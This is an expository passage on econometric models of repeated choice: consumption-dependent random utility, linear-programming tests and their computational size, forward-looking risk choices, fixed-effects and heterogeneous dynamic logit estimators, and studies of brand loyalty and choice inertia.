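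Data from two periods can correct the error. If the shop stocks only a in some weeks and only b in others, and both the week after, the analyst observes the probabilities of 0.818 and 0.378 directly and can calculate the long-run share from them. The December 2024 version of *Consumption Dependent Random Utility* includes a parametric application of this kind, in which Turansick shows how to predict the long-run perturbation of choices.

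With more than two brands, the static logit may not fit at all. Let w_x be e raised to the appeal of x, W the sum of these weights over the menu, and k = e^γ. The long-run share of x is then proportional to

w_x · (W + (k − 1) · w_x).

A static logit requires the ratio of a's share to b's to be the same whatever else is on the menu. Here the ratio depends on W. If the shop adds a brand c that is as appealing as b, the gap an analyst would infer between a and b falls from 0.73 to 0.69.

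This model can even violate regularity when γ is greater than ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Suppose b has a weight of 10, a has a weight of 0.2, and having drunk a brand last time multiplies its weight by ten. When only a and b are available, a gets about 24 of every 10,000 purchases. If the shop adds c with a weight of 3, a gets about 26. This happens because some of b's drinkers move to c, and c's drinkers are more likely to switch to a. About 0.5% of them do so each week, compared with 0.2% of b's drinkers. The rise is tiny, but it shows that regularity can fail under a simple habit as well as under an unusual pattern of cravings.

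### People who know the choice will repeat

Long-run frequencies can also mislead when consumption has no effect on later preferences. In Lu and Saito's model, where preferences depend on a state such as mood, the person looks ahead and knows that the same menu will come back. In state s, the utility of consuming c today and facing menu z tomorrow is

u(c, z) = φ_s(c, E[utility of the best option in z tomorrow]),

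where φ_s combines today's consumption with the value of what follows.

Lu and Saito's example is a repeated choice between $3 for certain and a gamble that pays $10 or nothing with equal chances. They use Epstein–Zin preferences, which separate a person's dislike of risk from their wish for steady consumption over time. If the dislike of risk is stronger, the person takes the gamble a larger share of the time when the choice repeats more frequently, because a bad result today matters less if there is always another chance tomorrow. In their numerical example, someone who would take the safe option in a one-time choice takes the gamble more than 80% of the time when the choice repeats. An analyst who ignored the repetition would conclude that this risk-averse person mostly likes risk.

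A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a person values a gamble by averaging the square roots of its possible results and squaring the average. In a one-time choice, the gamble is worth (√10/2)² = $2.50, so the person takes the $3. Now suppose the choice repeats forever, and each result is 10% of today's payment plus 90% of the value of what follows. If the person always gambles, the value of continuing is about 4.87. Taking the $3 today and gambling afterwards would give 0.3 + 4.38 = 4.68, so the person prefers to gamble. The person is less averse to risking today's money because it is now a small part of a larger total.

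Lu and Saito prove that an analyst can safely ignore what follows only if φ_s has the standard form

φ_s(c, v) = (1 − β_s) · w_s(c) + β_s · v,

where w_s is a utility function for today's consumption, v is the value of what follows, and β_s is a discount factor. The value of continuing is then the same for both options and drops out of the comparison. Most applied models of dynamic discrete choice assume this form, so they rule out the bias from the start.

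Someone who forms habits and looks ahead could show both biases, but the biases appear at different times. Before the first choice, an experimenter could tell some people that they will face the same choice again and tell others that they won't. The prospect of repetition can change that first choice, whereas a habit formed during the experiment can only affect later ones.

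## What tests and estimates on real data show

Complete monotonicity and marginality are conditions on choice frequencies at every pair of menus. Three brands give 49 such pairs, and few shops will have offered all of them. Turansick therefore sets up two tests of CDRUM that work with whatever menus the analyst has observed. Both use linear programming to check whether a set of linear equations has a solution with no negative numbers.

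### Two linear programs

In one program, the unknowns are the shares of deterministic types. A type is one of the fixed lists described earlier, with one preference order for period one and, for each option, an order for period two after consuming it. The analyst looks for shares r, all zero or more, such that

p(x, y, A, B) = the total share r of all types that choose x from A and then y from B

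for every observed pair of menus. This extends a test that Kitamura and Stoye developed for static random utility in *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models* (2016), where each type has a single preference order.

In the other program, the unknowns are the two-period Möbius sums q(x, y, A, B), including those for menus that nobody has observed. They must be zero or more and must add up to the observed frequencies. Marginality becomes an equation between the sums. For every x in A, and every nonempty B that leaves out at least one option,

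Σ q(x, y, A, B) over y in B = Σ q(x, z, A, B ∪ {z}) over z outside B.

This is the rule from the flow diagrams that the flow out of a node must equal the flow into it. Further equations require the choice shares at each unobserved menu to add up to one. Turansick proves that each program has a solution exactly when some CDRUM fits the observed data.

Data from a few menus may rule out little, as a two-brand example shows. Suppose some branches of a shop stock both a and b in each of two weeks, and 34% of their shoppers buy a twice, 16% buy a then b, 16% buy b then a, and 34% buy b twice, as in the three worlds from earlier. Other branches, with similar customers, stock only a in week one and both brands in week two. Let s be the share of customers at these other branches who choose a in week two.

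Half the customers would have chosen a in week one anyway. At the first branches, these customers drank a, and then 34% of all customers chose it again and 16% switched. The other half drank b there, so the data don't show what they would do after drinking a. CDRUM therefore allows any value of s from 34% to 84%. The Möbius sums give the same limits, because s − 0.34 and (1 − s) − 0.16 must both be at least zero.

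All three worlds are consistent with CDRUM, including the two where consumption has no effect, though a share of 25% would refute it. The narrower model in which t depends only on preferences allows only a share of 50%, so it fails in world two.

Neither program can test the model in which t depends only on the choice. That model's extra condition, choice set independence, compares ratios of frequencies, and a mixture of two populations that each satisfy it usually violates it. In world one, for example, each type of shopper chooses independently from week to week and so satisfies the condition, but the whole population does not.

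Real frequencies come from samples, so they can violate a model by chance even when the model is true. In the three-brand example, one Möbius sum is the difference between two shares that are both 30%. If the analyst estimated each share from 100 shoppers, the difference would have a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points and would be negative nearly half the time. Turansick notes that both programs have the form covered by a hypothesis test that Fang and colleagues developed in 2023. The test checks whether linear equations have a nonnegative solution, taking sampling error into account.

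Turansick explains how to carry out these tests but does not apply them to data.

### How large the programs get

A type contains n + 1 preference orders, so n options allow (n!)ⁿ⁺¹ types, or 1,296 with three brands. The February 2025 version of Christopher Turansick's paper, the latest on the author's page in the economics research index RePEc, instead gives n(n!)², even though it defines a type the same way. With three brands, that formula gives 108, which is the number of probabilities in the transition function.

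| Options | n(n!)², as printed | Types, (n!)ⁿ⁺¹ | Equations in the Möbius program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| 3 | 108 | 1,296 | 216 |
| 4 | 2,304 | 7,962,624 | 1,472 |
| 5 | 72,000 | about 3 trillion | 8,800 |

Turansick compares the printed numbers with the last column and concludes that the Möbius program is smaller when there are at least four options. With the correct count, it is already smaller with three options, and the difference in size grows much faster.

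If every shop stocks at least two brands in week one, nobody drinks the brand they rank last that week, so the data can't depend on what they would want after drinking it. With four brands, this reduces the number of types an analyst could tell apart to 331,776.

*Column Generation Algorithms for Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models* (2018) describes a method that avoids listing every type by starting with a few and adding others only as needed. At each step, the computer finds the best fit to the data using the current types, then searches for another type that would improve it. Turansick calculates how many types such a method would need with the best possible selection. The formula gives about 66 for three brands and 562 for four, which is fewer than the number of equations in the Möbius program. The right types are hard to find because the analyst doesn't know in advance which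 ones generated the data.

Computing time has limited even static tests. Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026), in *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*, describe a 25-option pilot data set from an experiment on choice overload. Existing methods took 57 hours to run a standard test on it, because the test repeats the calculation on many resampled versions of the data. Largely for this reason, the researchers who collected the data used a smaller set in their final paper. Chang and colleagues cut the time to about 25 minutes by working with Möbius sums and flows instead of types, and by using a graphics card.

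Larger sets of options can also make a test more informative. When Chang and colleagues repeated the test on random subsets of 12 options plus the default, most subsets gave weaker evidence against random utility than the full set did.

Their methods are for the static model and are limited mainly by memory. On a computer with 32 gigabytes of graphics memory, the method based on Möbius sums can handle 24 options, which require about 201 million sums. CDRUM needs a sum for every combination of two choices and the two menus they were made from, so 11 options require 127 million sums and 12 require 604 million. A two-period version with the same memory could therefore handle about 11 options, if memory were the only constraint.

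### Tastes that change, but not because of consumption

Kashaev and colleagues extended Kitamura and Stoye's test to a dynamic model in which preferences can change over time in any way that does not depend on consumption. A type in this model has just one preference order per period. In the notation used here, the test assumes that t depends only on preferences, but each period's preferences can depend on all earlier ones.

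The model also covers purchases under changing budgets. Suppose a shopper spends $12 a week on coffee and tea. In some weeks coffee costs $1 a cup and tea $2, and in others the prices are reversed. Someone who buys more than four cups of coffee when coffee is expensive could buy the same drinks for less when tea is expensive. If their preferences are stable and they always want more to drink, they would therefore not buy more than four cups of tea when tea is expensive. So in a single week, the share of shoppers who would buy more than four cups of coffee if coffee were expensive and the share who would buy more than four cups of tea if tea were expensive can add up to at most 100%.

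Following the same people over two weeks adds another restriction. Some shoppers may buy more than four coffees in week one, when coffee is expensive, and more than four teas in week two, when tea is expensive. Changing tastes can explain both purchases, but a fixed ranking can't. The share of shoppers who do this still can't exceed the share who buy more than four coffees and then more than four teas when coffee is cheap in week one and tea is cheap in week two. Anyone who would buy that much of a drink at the high price would also buy that much at the low price.

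Consumption could break this rule by changing later preferences. If coffee is cheap in week one, people might drink so much that they still want it in week two. The budget test would then reject the model even if everyone always bought their favourite bundle.

The application to real choices uses data collected from August to September 2018 on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. There, 2,135 people chose between three lotteries, two at a time. The first paid 0 or 50 tokens and the second paid 10 or 30, with equal chances in both cases. The third was an even mixture of the other two, so it paid each of the four amounts with a one-quarter chance. Everyone faced all three pairs once, in random order.

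About 8% of participants chose in a cycle, such as the first lottery over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. No single ranking explains such choices. If everyone had picked at random, 25% would have chosen in a cycle. The test did not reject the model with changing preferences (p = 0.72), and simulations suggested that the test could detect violations of the model even in small samples.

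The test did reject a version in which people maximise expected utility in each period (p < 0.001). Because the third lottery is a mixture of the other two, an expected-utility maximiser must rank it between them or be indifferent among all three. Only two of the six strict rankings put the third lottery in the middle.

These results are weak evidence about whether consumption changes later preferences. The experiment paid each person for one randomly selected choice, so it gave them little to consume. CDRUM also fits any data that the narrower model fits, so the test can't favour the narrower model over it.

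The study needed people to face different menus in each period. If an analyst pools records from several periods to test static random utility, changing tastes can cause the test to reject the model. Suppose everyone prefers b in week one, when the shop stocks a, b and c, and everyone prefers a in week two, when it stocks only a and b. In the pooled records, adding c appears to raise b's share from 0% to 100%. This violates regularity, although everyone bought their favourite brand both times.

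### When the record starts in the middle

Most studies of repeated purchases instead use a parametric model, such as a logit with a bonus for the last choice. The analyst follows households over time and estimates how much a purchase raises the chance of buying the same brand again. Households have usually bought the product before the records begin, so their first recorded purchase depends on both their tastes and their earlier habits, and the analyst has no data on either. Economists call this the initial-conditions problem.

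Suppose half the shoppers tend to prefer a and half tend to prefer b:

| Type of shopper | Chance of a after drinking a | Chance of a after drinking b | Long-run share of a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards a | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Leans towards b | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

For both types, drinking a instead of b raises the chance of choosing a next time by 20 percentage points. If the records start after the shoppers have settled into their long-run habits, 75% of those whose first recorded purchase is a are the type that leans towards a. Of all the shoppers whose first recorded purchase is a, 70% choose a again the following week (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7). Of those whose first recorded purchase is b, 30% choose a the following week.

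An analyst who assumed that the first recorded purchase was unrelated to tastes would attribute the whole 40-point gap, twice the true effect, to drinking brand a. The assumption would be correct if both brands were new and a coin toss decided which one each shopper drank first. The gap would then be 60% − 40% = 20 points.

### Fixed effects

A fixed-effects estimator does not require the researcher to specify how tastes vary or how they relate to the first purchase. In *Panel Data Discrete Choice Models with Lagged Dependent Variables* (2000), Honoré and Kyriazidou developed one for the logit model with a lagged choice. The estimator compares records in which a household's permanent taste cancels out.

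Let v be the permanent gap in appeal between a and b for one shopper, and γ the bonus for repeating the last choice. The odds of choosing a over b are e^(v+γ) after drinking a and e^(v−γ) after drinking b. Now compare two four-week records, "a, a, b, b" and "a, b, a, b". Both start with a, end with b and contain each brand twice. Given that the first purchase is a, the ratio of their probabilities is

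[P(a after a) × P(b after b)] / [P(a after b) × P(b after a)] = e^(v+γ) / e^(v−γ) = e^(2γ).

The ratio doesn't depend on the taste v or the distribution of first purchases, so it is the same for every shopper with the same γ. In the example above, 4.8% of all shoppers have the record "a, a, b, b" and 1.8% have "a, b, a, b". Their ratio is 2.67, which gives the correct γ of about 0.49 for both types.

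This method uses only 13% of the shoppers, because only these two records and their mirror images, which start with b, are informative about γ. When prices also vary, Honoré and Kyriazidou's method relies on shoppers who faced the same or nearly the same prices in the third and fourth weeks. There may be few such shoppers if several prices change often.

The analyst also can't work out from γ alone how much consumption changes a shopper's choices, because the effect depends on v too. With γ = 0.49, consumption changes the chance of choosing a by 20 percentage points for both types in the example, but by only about 2 points for someone with v = 4, who likes a so much that they nearly always choose it anyway. Estimating the average effect therefore requires information about v, which the method was designed to do without.

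The method assumes that, for each household, the choice in period t depends only on the previous choice and on logit noise that is independent across periods. World three violates this assumption because preferences tend to persist from one period to the next. The same calculation there gives a γ of about 0.75, as in world two, even though past consumption has no effect on preferences. So the method removes permanent differences in taste but not differences that drift over time.

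*Dynamic demand for differentiated products with fixed-effects unobserved heterogeneity* uses fixed effects to model shoppers who look ahead and have only a few recorded purchases. It separates the effect of the last brand bought from the effect of the time since the last purchase. The time effect might occur because people still have coffee at home, so an analyst who left it out could mistake having coffee left for satiation.

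### When the effect differs between people

Households may differ in how strongly they respond to past choices as well as in their permanent tastes. Browning and Carro (2009), in *Dynamic binary outcome models with maximal heterogeneity*, give every person i three probabilities:

- Pᵢ, the chance that the event happens in the first recorded period
- Gᵢ, the chance that it happens if it did not happen in the last period
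- Hᵢ, the chance that it happens if it did happen in the last period

The effect of the last outcome is Hᵢ − Gᵢ, which can be positive for one person and negative for another. The three probabilities can be related in any way, so the model allows the first outcome to depend on a person's lasting tendencies.

Browning and Carro show why a common γ can be too restrictive. A cautious worker may take a safe job and so have a lower risk of becoming unemployed than a less cautious worker. If the cautious worker does lose the job, the same caution may lead to a longer search and a higher risk of remaining unemployed. A logit with a common γ rules out this reversal, because the worker with the lower risk of unemployment after a year in work must also have the lower risk after a year with unemployment.

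Their model still assumes that only the latest outcome matters and that each person's probabilities stay constant. The records can partly test these assumptions. For example, "a, a, b, a" and "a, b, a, a" start with the same brand and contain the same switches and repeats in a different order. Under the model, any given person is equally likely to produce either record, so the two must be equally common in the population. With seven periods, there are 128 possible records, and the model imposes 84 equations of this kind. A habit that builds up over several purchases would usually violate them.

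Allowing people to differ this much makes estimation harder. Browning and Carro show that, in general, researchers can't identify the full distribution of Pᵢ, Gᵢ and Hᵢ from short records, however many people they observe. Researchers can identify it if they assume a limited number of types of person, and longer records let them include more types.

One study applied the model to unemployment in a panel of Danish workers with 24 periods. The workers had very similar observed characteristics, but their patterns of unemployment differed greatly. The business cycle strongly influenced unemployment for some workers and had no influence for others. A single average effect would hide these differences. It may also be small just because most people are far from the point where an extra influence would change what they do.

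The model, like the fixed-effects estimator, can't distinguish a habit from drifting preferences, because Hᵢ − Gᵢ is 0.36 in both worlds two and three.

### Margarine and orange juice

The best-known study of this problem using grocery purchases is *State Dependence and Alternative Explanations for Consumer Inertia* (2010) by Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi, which followed American households' purchases of margarine and refrigerated orange juice. Households tended to buy the brand they had bought last time, and this tendency remained after the researchers allowed tastes to vary flexibly between households.

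To check for differences in taste that the model had missed, Dubé and colleagues randomly reordered each household's purchases and estimated the model again. Reordering keeps the number of times a household bought each brand but changes which purchase follows which. The estimated effect of past purchases largely disappeared. It should have remained if it reflected only leftover differences in taste, so the order of purchases mattered.

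In world one, where tastes are fixed, 68% of purchases repeat the last brand both before and after the reordering. In worlds two and three, the figure falls from 68% to about 50% if the records are long. The check can therefore rule out world one, but it can't distinguish a habit from drifting tastes.

Discounts can help to separate the effect of past consumption from drifting tastes. A shopper who buys a brand at a deep discount may not like it much that week. People should therefore be less likely to repeat a discounted purchase than one at full price if drifting tastes cause repeat purchases, but the discount should matter less if consumption causes them. Dubé and colleagues concluded that drifting tastes did not explain their results.

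A past purchase could also affect later choices without making people like the brand more. Shoppers might buy the same brand to avoid searching the shelf, in which case a prominent display of another brand should make them more likely to switch. They might also still be learning about the brands, in which case the effect should fade with experience. The data supported neither explanation but were consistent with loyalty, meaning that buying or consuming a brand raised its appeal.

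The main model assumes that, for each household, t depends only on the last choice. As in other models with a bonus for the last choice, loyalty is hard to distinguish from a psychological cost of switching.

More recent estimates differ in sign between products. Lévy-Garboua and colleagues found satiation for some styles of music, while people in the Swiss survey of hypothetical trips tended to repeat their last choice. Both results can hold, since someone can be loyal to a margarine and get bored with a song, but analysts can infer little about one product from an effect measured for another.

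### Purchases are not consumption

Habit and satiation depend on when people consume a product, but scanner data record when they buy it. A shopper who buys six packets of cereal in a sale may eat them over two months. *When Does Static Willingness to Pay Mislead?* (2026) develops a test that uses prices and purchases to check for habits for product characteristics, such as the sugar or salt in cereal. It cautions that purchase data may not separate habit from other causes of persistence unless the analyst knows how purchases relate to consumption.

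According to the same paper, adding up consumption over long periods can produce a pattern that an analyst could mistake for habit. If a household's spending follows a random walk, today's change is unrelated to yesterday's, but changes in its quarterly averages still have a correlation of about 0.25 from one quarter to the next. The correlation arises because a change in the middle of a quarter affects only part of that quarter's average, and the rest of its effect appears in the next quarter's.

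Aggregation can also hide real changes in behaviour. Lévy-Garboua and colleagues designed their experiment around single choices because totals over time and across products usually hide how people explore. In monthly totals, someone who tries five brands and then settles on one in the same month may look like someone who enjoys variety.

### Inertia without a habit in preferences

People may repeat a choice because deciding again takes effort. Khaw and Zorrilla (2018) tested this in *Deeper Habits* with a game in which past choices should not have mattered. In each round, the computer offered a property for $1 million of game money, and the participant could buy it or pass. Each property gave a one-time payment, drawn independently each round. Participants started with $11 million and had a 10% chance of receiving another $4 million in any round. The game had a 0.2% chance of ending after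 each round, and any money unspent when it ended was worthless.

On average, a participant received enough money to buy four properties every ten rounds, so it made sense to wait for good offers. The best strategy was to buy when the payment exceeded a threshold that depended only on how much money was left. Once the analyst controls for the money left and the current offer, the previous decision should not help predict the next one.

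Khaw and Zorrilla studied 27,638 decisions by 24 people and found that participants' choices depended on what they had done before. The participants had all the information they needed on the screen and as much time as they wanted. The computer also returned the cursor to the midpoint between the two buttons after every round, so repeating a choice didn't save any hand movement.

Khaw and Zorrilla show that models of habit formation can't account for this inertia. They explain it with a model in which people sometimes rely on their past choices to save mental effort. They estimate that the inertia reduced participants' consumption, meaning the payments from the properties they bought, by about 1%. Participants took only 1.3 seconds per round on average, so even a small saving in effort may have been worthwhile over hundreds of rounds.

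The experiment does not show that people lack habits in ordinary life. Khaw and Zorrilla say it can't rule out habits in preferences, and buying imaginary properties for money is quite different from drinking coffee. In interpreting the results, they also assume that participants wanted only to earn as much as possible, so that buying one property did not make buying another more enjoyable.

The experiment is still a problem for panel estimates, because a shopper who picks up last week's brand to avoid thinking about it looks like one who has come to prefer it. Both would produce a positive γ, and a transition function that moves the last choice up the ranking could describe both. But the two shoppers might respond differently to a large price cut on another brand. In Khaw and Zorrilla's model, the amount of inertia depends on the situation, so a γ estimated while prices were steady could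 be too large once prices change.
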